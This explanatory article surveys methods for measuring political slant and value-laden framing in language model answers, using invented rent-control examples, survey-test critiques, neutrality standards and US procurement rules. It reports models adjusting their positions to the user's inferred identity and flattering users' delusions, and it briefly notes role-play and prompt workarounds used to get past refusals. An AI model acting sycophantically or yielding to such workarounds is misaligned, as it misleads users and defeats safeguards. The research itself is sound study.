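# Measuring value-laden framing in open-ended language model outputs

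## What value-laden framing is and why survey answers do not reveal it

Many people now ask large language models, computer programs that write text in reply to a request, to explain public disputes such as those over immigration, abortion or taxes. The replies often contain no opinion, but they can still favour one side through the facts they include or leave out, the space they give each fact, and the words they use. Framing is value-laden when these choices suit one set of values in a dispute better than another. To measure it, researchers have to define the choices so that different people can count or rate them with similar results.

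For several years, most researchers gave language models political questionnaires and scored the options they picked. This method is quick, but it measures only stated opinions, and much framing occurs in text that does not state an opinion.

### Framing in the study of news

The concept of framing comes from research on news and public opinion. De Vreese and Lecheler note in *Framing Theory* that scholars in this field share no single definition. For measurement, it is enough to define framing as presenting an issue so that some aspects, causes or values stand out more than others.

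Entman (1993) gave a similar account in *Framing*, which aimed to bring together a scattered literature. On his definition, a writer frames a matter by selecting parts of it and making them "more salient", so that the text promotes a particular reading. That reading can define a problem, identify its cause, judge those involved, and recommend a remedy, though a frame need not do all four. His example is the Cold War frame in US foreign news. Reports treated certain civil wars as problems, identified communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression, and recommended American support for the other side.

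"Salient" means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Writers can make a point salient by where they place it, by repeating it, or by tying it to a familiar symbol. Readers can also notice an obscurely placed point because it fits what they already believe. So finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influenced anyone.

Entman treated what a text omits as just as important as what it includes. He observed that before the 1991 Gulf War, US news coverage offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war soon, or sanctions now with war likely later. The coverage debated these two remedies, with different facts and evaluations for each, but left negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait outside the frame. Someone who checked only whether the two remedies got fair treatment would not have noticed this omission. Entman also warned that people who code texts by comparing the total numbers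 of positive and negative statements treat every statement as equally prominent, and may misdescribe what most readers take away.

Researchers use "framing" for two different things, which Druckman (2001) separated in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*. In equivalence framing (he writes "equivalency"), the facts stay the same and only the words change, as with 5% unemployment and 95% employment. The standard demonstration is an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% of respondents preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, 78% preferred the gamble. In emphasis framing, the facts differ too, because a speaker stresses some relevant considerations over others, and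 listeners base their opinions on those. Druckman cites work by Sniderman and Theriault in which people tended to support more government spending on the poor when they heard that it helped poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when they heard that it raised taxes.

Emphasis framing is harder to measure than equivalence framing. In equivalence framing, both versions report the same fact, so they can be compared directly. To measure emphasis framing, somebody has to decide which considerations the text could have included and how much room each deserved. A model that writes a paragraph about a contested policy is mostly doing emphasis framing, so most of the difficulty in measuring its framing comes from these decisions.

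Political vocabulary falls between the two. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report for a conservative US think tank, cites a 2010 finding that left-leaning American news outlets tended to write "estate tax" and right-leaning ones "death tax" for the same tax. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) pairs "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" and cautions that such pairs are not always strictly equivalent, since a label can carry its own presuppositions.

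### Two invented answers about rent control

Suppose a user asks a model for a 150-word explanation of rent control, the legal limits on what landlords may charge. The request does not indicate which side to take, so the model's response is its default answer. Before reading any answers, a researcher lists eight considerations that an answer could include, four for rent control and four against. A list fixed before scoring is called a reference list, and the share of it that an answer includes is the answer's coverage. The researcher then collects two answers from the model.

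| Consideration | Side | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects sitting tenants from sudden increases | For | Yes | Yes |
| Makes housing costs predictable for low-income households | For | Yes | Yes |
| Gives tenants who cannot easily move more bargaining power | For | No | Yes |
| Keeps long-standing neighbourhoods together | For | No | No |
| Shrinks the supply of rental housing | Against | Yes | Yes |
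| Discourages owners from maintaining buildings | Against | Yes | Yes |
| Helps tenants whether or not they need help | Against | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps people in homes that no longer suit them | Against | Yes | No |

Answer A gives the case in favour 30 words. In full:

> Supporters say rent control protects sitting tenants from sudden increases that could force them to move. They also say it gives households on low incomes a more predictable housing bill.

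The case against takes 105 words and begins:

> Rent control shrinks the supply of rental housing. After San Francisco extended its rules in 1994, owners converted or redeveloped some of the newly covered buildings, which left fewer homes for rent.

Answer B gives each side 65 words. Its two halves begin:

> The case for rent control starts with security. Tenants can stay in their homes without fear of a sudden increase, and households on low incomes know what they will pay.

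> The case against starts with supply. Owners of controlled buildings may sell or convert them, and over time fewer homes remain for rent.

In each answer, the remaining words are a neutral opening sentence. Neither answer contains an error or a verdict, and both cover six of the eight considerations. The difference appears only when the researcher counts the considerations on each side. Answer A gives two for and four against, while Answer B gives three of each.

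### Four places where slant can lie

Stance is a text's position on a named issue, which can be for, against or neutral. Slant is a systematic tendency of a model's texts to favour one side, measured against a stated standard. One lopsided paragraph does not establish slant, because the next ten might lean the other way. The standard matters because someone who thinks the evidence against rent control is much stronger than the evidence for it could defend Answer A as accurate and call Answer B falsely balanced.

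Slant is most visible in a stated opinion, such as a closing line that rent control does more harm than good, but neither of the invented answers contains one.

Selection is the choice of what to include, and omission is leaving out something that the reference list contains. Answer A omits two of the four considerations in favour and none of those against. A reader can see this only by comparing the answer with the list.

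Emphasis is how much space, prominence, evidence and confidence an answer gives to what it includes. Answer A spends three and a half times as many words on the case against as on the case in favour. It also supports the case against with a finding from San Francisco but gives no evidence for the case in favour. Adding the two missing considerations in one short sentence would fix the selection but leave most of this imbalance.

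Another part of framing is wording, the terms and grammatical forms used to express a point. Answer A attributes the benefits to "supporters" but states the harms as fact. The phrase "supporters say" is hard to classify because it is a choice of words but also lowers the confidence of the claim, which is a matter of emphasis. Researchers who measure both wording and emphasis need to decide beforehand where such phrases belong, or they will count them twice.

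Other classifications use slightly different categories. *You Are What You Read* (2026), one of several annotated corpora of media bias, has separate labels for selection, framing, stance and loaded language in Hindi political news. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) has a taxonomy of slant in model answers that groups cherry-picking, missing context and spotlighting one side's successes or failures under information selection. Separating selection from emphasis is more useful for measurement, because a researcher needs a reference list to find omissions but can measure emphasis by counting the words given to each side.

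### How survey-style tests work

A survey-style test gives a model statements or questions written for people, has it choose from a fixed set of answers, and converts the choices into a score. The best known is the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the choices places each respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

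In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) put typical survey questions to 43 models. One prompt asked whether the model would favour or oppose using the US military to stop illegal border crossings, listed five options from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", and ended with "Make sure you answer with one of the options above." To deal with refusals, they used a second prompt that told the model to play a character free of its usual rules. The researchers point out that ideology also works through framing and through which issues seem important, and fixed options leave little room for either.

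Researchers have decent reasons to use these tests, which are cheap to run, give every model the same items, and produce results that are easy to compare. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test on such grounds and adds that models lean in the same direction across different questionnaires, though it concedes that fixed choices miss the richness of open-ended answers. Rozado reached a compatible result by combining questionnaires with three analyses of free text about politics. All four methods put conversational models left of centre on average, from what he calls a mostly American standpoint. Questionnaires therefore seem to give some information about the general direction in which models lean, but it is a mistake to treat the score as a description of what models write.

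### What happened when researchers loosened the format

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) argued in detail against constrained tests. They found 12 earlier articles that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of these used prompts that pushed the model to pick exactly one of the four options.

The researchers then gave ten models the 62 statements and the four options without instructing them to choose. Four models, including three of the four OpenAI GPT models tested, never gave a valid answer. The most compliant model, an early version of Mistral 7b, still failed to choose about a quarter of the time. Two of the researchers read 100 of the invalid answers and found that 63% argued for both sides of the statement, 22% argued for one side, and only 6% refused to answer. Text that argues for both sides can still favor one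 through selection and emphasis, and the test has no way to score it.

Models that were forced to choose did not answer consistently either. Röttger and colleagues tested two models that complied, rewording the opening question with near-synonyms such as "view" for "thoughts". GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14. Some rewordings moved a model's position on the chart by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

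In the final experiment, the same two models wrote free text, such as a blog post about the statement, instead of choosing from options. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the majority answer changed from agreement in the multiple-choice format to disagreement in the open-ended one, and no statement changed in the other direction. This one-sided pattern suggests that part of the shift came from a general tendency to agree or disagree in a given format, rather than from politics.

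Even these open answers were not what models write by default, because the prompt demanded a "clear stance by either agreeing or disagreeing". The experiment therefore shows that the format changes the stance, but not how a model frames an issue when nobody asks it to take sides. Röttger and colleagues recommended testing how values appear in a model's writing for a specific use, and some of them later did so with IssueBench, a large set of realistic writing requests.

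Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, criticized the Political Compass Test for its sparse documentation and loaded statements, and added items from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic study of social attitudes. Eleven models answered 89 statements in 30 prompt variants, three times each, which gave 88,110 responses. The models' rankings on the two questionnaires had a rank correlation of 0.6 on cultural issues and 0.71 on economic ones, where 1 would mean the same order. Two items on government assistance show how the rankings can differ. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, a right-wing answer, but also that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, a left-wing one.

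Of their ten ways of asking, one called for a number from 1 to 5 and the others allowed free text. The numerical format shifted the measured bias considerably, but in no consistent direction, so the ratings did not reflect the average of the models' free-text answers.

Their scoring rule also makes plain what a stance measure cannot register. For statements associated with one political side, they count the answers that agree ($A$), disagree ($D$) and remain neutral ($N$), and compute

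$$\text{Bias} = \frac{A - D}{A + D + N}$$

The total score is the bias for right-wing statements minus the bias for left-wing ones, divided by two. It runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). If a model responds to every statement as in Answer A, with arguments on both sides and no verdict, a classifier that looks for a verdict labels each response neutral. $A$ and $D$ are then both zero, and so is the total. A model that always writes like Answer B also scores zero. Faulborn and colleagues intend this because they treat ideology as a consistent set of ideas, so a model that argues for both sides does not count as biased. That is a sensible definition of ideology, but it gives the 30-to-105 split and the 65-to-65 split the same score.

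Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, and their percentages apply only to those models, but the practice they criticised continues. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that most studies of model values still ask for categorical answers, often a single token (a word or piece of a word), which limits what these studies can establish about longer text. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) applies the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, but acknowledges that the test's designers had Western politics in mind and that the test covers few current issues.

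Newer work also tests free-text answers and the effect of the user's phrasing. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked ten models contested questions from the United States, Britain and Australia, in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Swapping only the politically charged terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed models. A single questionnaire score would not show these reversals. However, the study still uses a stance score, and Answers A and B would probably both score at the midpoint.

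## Choosing the standard against which slant is measured

A slant score measures distance from a reference point, which the researcher has to choose. Faulborn and colleagues put zero at the point where a model's left-wing and right-wing verdicts cancel out, so their scale cannot separate the two rent-control answers. To separate them, a researcher first has to describe what an answer with no slant would look like. There are at least five possible standards, and applying different ones to the same text can lead to opposite verdicts.

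### Five candidate zero points

One option is equal treatment of opposed requests. If one user asks for the case for rent control and another asks for the case against, a model without slant answers both with the same depth and quality. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) adopts a version of this standard, in which a model may mirror the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and use of facts should not shift with the political lean of the prompt. Nobody has to decide who is right about rent control to apply this standard. However, a model can meet it and still favour one side. If the model gives Answer A to both tenants and landlords, it treats them equally, but both read 105 words against rent control and 30 in favour.

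A researcher could instead take public opinion as the zero point. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on how models should handle human disagreement, call this distributional pluralism and write it as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ an answer and $g$ a group of people. The share of the model's responses that give answer $y$ should be close to the share of people in the group who give it. The formula describes many responses to one question, so applying it to a single text requires a further decision, for example that a view held by 60% of people should get 60% of the words.

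Readers' judgments can also set the zero point. By this standard, an answer is neutral when people on both sides of the dispute see no slant in it, regardless of word counts.

A fourth candidate is coverage of the viewpoints people hold, which Wu and Bodhwani call Overton pluralism. In their hypothetical example, 50% of a city's residents want a broad expansion of car-free streets, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access. An answer meets the coverage standard if it includes all three positions, even at equal length. To match public opinion, a model's responses would have to be split 50%, 30% and 20% across those positions.

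Finally, a researcher can measure slant against the evidence. By this standard, an answer has no slant if it states each claim with the confidence that research supports, even if most of the well-supported claims favor one side.

### How the standards disagree about one answer

Answer B looks like the balanced one because it gives each side three considerations and 65 words. But suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of the city's residents support rent control and that a careful review finds stronger evidence for the three harms in Answer B than for the three benefits.

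| Standard | Verdict on Answer B |
|---|---|
| Equal treatment of opposed requests | No verdict until the model has answered a pair of opposed requests |
| Closeness to public opinion | Leans against rent control: supporters get 50% of the argument, not 60% |
| Neutrality as readers perceive it | Unknown until tenants, landlords and others have read it |
| Coverage of viewpoints | Incomplete if many residents want a middle course, such as controls that exempt new buildings |
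| Fidelity to the evidence | Leans towards rent control: weaker claims get as much room as stronger ones |

The same 65-to-65 split is biased against rent control by one standard and in favour of it by another, and neither researcher has made a mistake.

The choice of population also matters. Answer A gives supporters 22% of its argument, so it would match opinion almost exactly in a town where 22% of residents want rent control, while Answer B would be 28 points too favourable. Wu and Bodhwani add that a match with the whole population can hide errors about the groups within it. In their hypothetical case, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose an option. A model that gets the groups backwards still correctly predicts 50% overall, but misses each group by 60 percentage points.

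### Does the impossibility of neutrality defeat measurement?

If the zero points differ this much, perhaps none of them is neutral. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue for this conclusion on theoretical grounds, taking neutrality to mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They start from the claim that every response to a political topic takes some kind of position. A moderate answer does so because the centre is also a political position, and silence does so because inaction tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on particular values, such as tolerance and civility.

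They also argue that the people who select the training data and rate the outputs can pass their biases into the model. Because models generate text partly at random, a model that is neutral on average can still sometimes write a biased answer.

Fisher and colleagues draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer: refusing, giving related information without answering directly, presenting all reasonable viewpoints, and labelling the answer's bias. Three apply to a whole system, such as giving the same answer whatever is known about the user. The last is to have a variety of models with different leanings. Each has drawbacks. In their comparison, refusal is fair and safe but unhelpful, while presenting many viewpoints is fair and informative but less clear and less safe.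 Giving related information can also introduce a slant. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the model replies that the current share is 30%, the user may take this as an endorsement of 30%.

The distinction between bias in a single answer and bias in the whole model matters for measurement, because a model can score zero for slant on every answer and still be biased. For example, a refusal favours nobody when read alone, but a model that refuses only one side's requests is biased as a system.

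If it is true that every answer takes a position, then no answer is neutral from every point of view, and slant has no absolute zero. Texts can still be compared with a declared reference. OpenAI already seems to be in this situation. Its staff wrote reference answers to illustrate the company's own idea of objectivity, and even these scored above zero on a scale from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (very biased). OpenAI could still report that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

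Fisher and colleagues also argue that neutrality is impossible to evaluate, because the consequences of an action are uncertain and nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intent. This is a good objection to claims about how a model affects voters or what its developer wanted, but a weak one to counting which considerations an answer includes.

Slant has no absolute zero, and changing the standard can change which of two answers counts as more slanted. Height also depends on a convention, sea level, but changing that convention leaves the order of the mountains the same. Answer B is closer to public opinion than Answer A in the city where 60% support rent control, but further from it in the town where 22% do. A claim that one model is less slanted than another is therefore incomplete without its standard, and it is more convincing if the ranking holds under a different standard.

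### False balance, and the line between facts and values

Giving each side equal space can mislead readers. Fisher and colleagues use the term "both-sidesism" for presenting a less credible view alongside a more credible one at the same length, so that readers take them to be equally sound. An answer that gave 65 words to the claim that vaccines work and 65 to the claim that they do not would be balanced by word count but would misinform the reader.

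The usual reply is to separate settled facts from contested values, and to use evidence as the standard for the facts and coverage or equal treatment as the standard for the values. A model should report what the research found about whether owners in San Francisco converted buildings after 1994, because that is a factual question. It should set out the competing views on whether the security of sitting tenants is worth a smaller rental market, because the answer depends on what people value. OpenAI builds this distinction into its definition of bias, which includes one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist" and the user has not asked for a single side.

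This is a sensible working rule, but people draw the line in different places. OpenAI's definition depends mostly on what counts as "legitimate", and the proposal to present all reasonable viewpoints depends mostly on what counts as "reasonable". Fisher and colleagues, who take the latter idea from the philosopher John Rawls, note that he left the term vague on purpose.

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that models trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. On honesty, he points out that false claims about climate change and vaccines are more common on the far right, so a model that corrects them will look biased on a political scale. He cites a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues in which training for truthfulness increased models' left-leaning bias. On harmlessness, he argues that developers' rules against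 hateful or exclusionary content already contain progressive values.

The general point about honesty seems right, because an accurate model will score away from the middle of a left-right scale when the evidence on an issue favours one side's claims. The word "must" is much harder to defend. On climate and vaccines, the far right rejects mainstream science, but a different selection of issues could tilt the result the other way. For instance, the San Francisco finding in Answer A is more welcome to opponents of rent control, who are more often on the right. The argument about harmlessness also depends on which harms developers choose to count, and that choice is a value judgement.

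The same difficulty affects the selection of facts. Two writers can report only well-supported findings about rent control, one about homes lost from the market and the other about tenants who avoided eviction. Evidence can support both findings without showing which should come first. A researcher who judges claims against the evidence still needs another standard for judging emphasis.

### Left and right are only one axis

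A standard defines the neutral point, but a researcher also has to choose the dimension along which to measure slant. Most studies use a left-right scale, usually the American one. OpenAI, for example, wrote its questions from liberal, neutral and conservative perspectives and drew many of its topics from US party platforms. That is a natural choice for a company worried about partisan complaints, but it leaves out value conflicts that do not divide the parties, many of which come up in ordinary advice.

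Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad when her parents want her to stay and help care for her grandmother. One answer opens with her career and her right to live her own life, and mentions the family only at the end, as a source of guilt to manage. Another opens with what she owes her parents and treats the job as something she could postpone. Neither mentions politics, and a left-right classifier would probably rate both as neutral, but they are far apart on an axis from family duty to personal freedom.

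The researcher can score this axis with the same tools. The reference list would include the grandmother's needs, the parents' health, the user's ambitions and the chance that the offer will not return. In the paired prompts, one user would want help with leaving and the other with staying. The researcher again has to choose a zero point, and one based on public opinion would differ between countries. Wu and Bodhwani warn that matching a country's dominant norm can hide much disagreement within that country.

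Developers' guidelines give some reason to expect slant in models' outputs. Hagendorff observes that they stress avoiding harm and being fair, but do not tell models to honour loyalty, authority or sanctity, values that moral psychologists associate more with conservatives. If he is right, models might favour personal freedom in family advice as well as progressive positions in politics, though he did not test this.

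### The standard in US government purchasing

Governments that buy language models also have to choose a standard. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which requires agency heads to buy only models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under the truth-seeking principle, which is close to the evidence standard, models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

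The principle of ideological neutrality is harder to classify. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specifications or evaluations. The order combines a ban on manipulation with a disclosure rule, but sets no zero point for measuring either. Its reference to intent also has the problem that Fisher and colleagues raised, since a slanted answer does not show whether anyone intended the slant.

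The order's line between fact and ideology is also disputed. It lists unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI concepts, but many social scientists treat both as subjects for empirical research. A model that summarised this research could be following the truth-seeking principle, yet an official could judge that it violated the neutrality principle.

In December, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issues rules to federal agencies, followed with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The guidance repeats both principles but leaves out the mention of DEI. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it lapses after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. Vendors must supply basic documents and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies may also request the results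 of bias evaluations, and OMB gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example. This example suggests equal treatment as the standard, but OMB set no passing score.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the government, then tried to write the principles into contracts. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply and again named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma. The government could test models with its own benchmarks and did not have to disclose them. According to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, a second draft in June dropped the reference to diversity but imposed a stricter duty, requiring contractors to "ensure" compliance.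 Under that draft, the government had to disclose its benchmarks only if it cited bias as grounds for acting against a contractor.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026. It replaces the earlier principles with a single duty, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts or analysis, as quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause no longer bans embedding partisan or ideological judgments. It takes effect on 19 October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Wiley expects formal rulemaking to follow, so the wording may change again.

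The contractor's main duty thus now rests on something like the evidence standard, but neutrality still matters in federal purchasing. The executive order still binds agencies, and contractors must still provide documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request. The government also keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that she did not know exactly what this phrase means and that it could mean very different things to different people. A vendor whose model writes Answer A could defend its sentence about San Francisco as accurate but could not predict whether an official would call the whole answer ideological.

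## Choosing the prompts, the simulated user and the number of samples

After choosing a standard, a researcher collects answers to measure. A slant score describes only those answers, which are a sample of the many a model could give about a topic such as rent control. Changing the request, the apparent user or the software between the user and the model can shift the score by more than the difference between two models.

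### Topics and tasks

An average over topics can hide slant. If a model favours the left on abortion and the right on policing, the two may cancel, leaving an overall score similar to that of a model with no slant on either. Reporting each topic separately avoids this but requires enough answers on every topic.

The mix of topics also affects how large a slant looks. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, compared six models' multiple-choice answers with those of Americans who had taken the same surveys. Over 1,540 questions, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57% to 63%. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, they were closer to Democrats on 75% to 82%. Both results are correct, but they are hard to interpret without a description of the questions.

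A set of prompts can also lean in one direction. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 statements in the Political Compass Test on which agreement is right-wing and only 20 on which it is left-wing, so a respondent who tends to agree scores further to the right. Free-text prompts would have the same fault if most of them were about the drawbacks of regulation and few about its benefits. Researchers can help guard against this by taking topics from a list that somebody else drew up. For *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Fu, Meng and colleagues based their topics on schemes that political scientists use to classify policies and party positions. They kept five domains (economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy), none of which is devoted to crime, religion or the family.

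Prompts need to vary in task as well as topic, because a test with only one kind of task won't detect slant in the others. An explanation of rent control might leave out a consideration, while a summary of a council debate might be slanted in whom it quotes. A speech for a tenants' meeting ought to be one-sided, so it reveals slant only when compared with a speech for landlords. IssueBench gets its variety from templates based on real writing requests, and Anthropic's prompt set covers each topic with several kinds of task.

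### Wording, direction and length

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that models sometimes switched sides when only the charged terms in a prompt changed, so using one prompt per topic is risky. With several wordings, a researcher can separate the effect of the topic on a score from the effect of the wording.

An underspecified request, such as "explain rent control", produces a default answer. A directed request specifies what the model should deliver, and the most directed kind requires a choice. Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterms and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The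 consumer versions of Grok and ChatGPT declined to recommend anyone when asked the same direct question.

OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Parikh said that simple prompts could get around the refusals, and that the models also searched for different things. Grok searched more often for crime, immigration, energy or taxes, while ChatGPT searched more often for the candidates' positions on abortion or healthcare. A forced choice can expose a preference that refusals hide, but it does not show that the preference affects ordinary explanations. The search terms are better evidence on that point, because an answer that draws on searches about abortion will probably stress abortion.

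A length limit changes where slant can appear. At 150 words, each of the two rent-control answers had room for only six of the eight considerations. At 700 words, both could include all eight, and any slant would lie in emphasis or wording. A short limit shows which considerations a model favors, but it will overstate omissions for users who normally get long answers. Without a limit, longer answers tend to score better on coverage simply because they have more room.

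### The user whom the model infers

Even when a prompt contains nothing about the user, a model may respond as if a particular kind of person had written it. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this in April 2026 on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the Political Compass Test, 25 items from a Pew Research Center political quiz, and questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, a long-running US survey. In the first round, the prompts gave no information about the asker. In the second, they repeated the Political Compass Test, the quiz and the 500 most partisan panel questions, and varied only a sentence about who was asking, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The two rounds produced 30,990 responses in total.

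For the panel questions, they calculated whether a model's answer was closer to the answers of Democratic or Republican respondents.

| Asker's stated identity | Share of the 500 questions on which a model was closer to Democrats (range over six models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the same model's share with no identity |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
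| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative identity lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points and put every model closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models crossed from the left half of the scale to the right. The progressive identity had much less effect. Törnberg and Schimmel also measured the distance between the models' answers and those of each party's supporters, and on this measure the average shift to the right was eight times the shift to the left. A ceiling effect could explain part of this asymmetry, because a model that already sides with Democrats on three quarters of the questions has little room to move further left.

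Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models treat an unidentified asker as a researcher who expects left-leaning answers. In a follow-up on the 30 most partisan questions, each model had to say which option the asker wanted to hear. With no identity stated, the models named the Democratic option 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one. When they had to describe the asker, 94% of 353 replies named a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst. However, the models rated this person 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the midpoint. Törnberg and Schimmel also acknowledge that a model's account of its answer may not match the process that produced it. The effect of the stated identity is well supported, but the explanation for the default lean is more tentative.

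Researchers who study free text can use the same method of varying the asker and reporting the whole range of results, but the percentages do not carry over. When a model has to return a single letter, a slight change can switch its answer, while in free text the same change might add a sentence or move a paragraph. The model's inference that the asker is a researcher may not carry over either, because in 91% of the descriptions the clue was the multiple-choice format, which a request to explain rent control does not have.

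Fu and colleagues gave 13 models short news items with evidence for both sides and asked for an opinion of up to 200 words. In some runs, the model's standing instructions also described the user's political type, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Three model graders scored the answers from −10 (left) to 10 (right). The description alone shifted all 13 models towards the views associated with the group, by as much as 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. The graders marked 9% of answers as omitting one side's facts or arguments when the prompt contained nothing about the user, 20% when it included the description, and 28% when the user stated an opinion instead.

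The models that changed their answers most when given a description of the user often changed them least when given the user's opinion (rank correlation −0.76). A researcher who simulates only one kind of user can therefore miss that a model's answers change with the user. All the prompts were requests for the model's opinion, so these results do not describe default answers.

### One reply or a conversation

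Most of these tests score a single reply, but real conversations can be much longer. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican unless the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and that he is on the left on immigration. That gives a model far more to adapt to than a one-line label. Fu and colleagues say their single-reply figures are plausibly a lower bound for this reason.

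Putting many questions into one prompt does not solve the problem. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* criticised an early study for asking dozens of questions at once, since a model might answer differently if each question were asked in a separate session.

Averages over a conversation can also hide changes from turn to turn. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied delusion and flattery in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. A language model played a user with conspiratorial, delusional or pseudo-scientific ideas, and research assistants graded each reply for eight behaviours, such as pushing back or treating a delusion as true. In the ChatGPT product, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most at the fourth turn and less afterwards, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. A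 political test that reports only an average could similarly miss a model that starts balanced and later sides with the user.

### Bare model or consumer product

Researchers usually query a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send prompts and collect answers in bulk. Most people instead use a consumer product, to which the company may add its own instructions, web search, memory and filters.

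Kirgis and colleagues ran half of their conversations on ChatGPT's website and half through the API, using the API versions that OpenAI provides for evaluating the website's models. GPT-4o's score for negative behaviours was nearly twice as high through the API as on the website. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct the API results for both models.

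The API results also changed over time. In August 2025 GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive on these prompts. By October, under the same model name, it showed more positive behaviour than negative, by a similar factor. The exact ratios are uncertain, because each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations and the human graders agreed only moderately.

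Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, using seven chatbot systems and nine standard tests. Even with memory and other personal settings turned off, API answers scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average and were more consistent across repeats. They then tried to reproduce the products by adding approximate copies of their hidden instructions, but this reduced the average gap, regardless of direction, only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the randomness settings did not close it either. Most of these tests have correct answers, so the figures cannot be converted into a measure of slant, but they suggest that outsiders cannot rebuild a product from the parts available to them.

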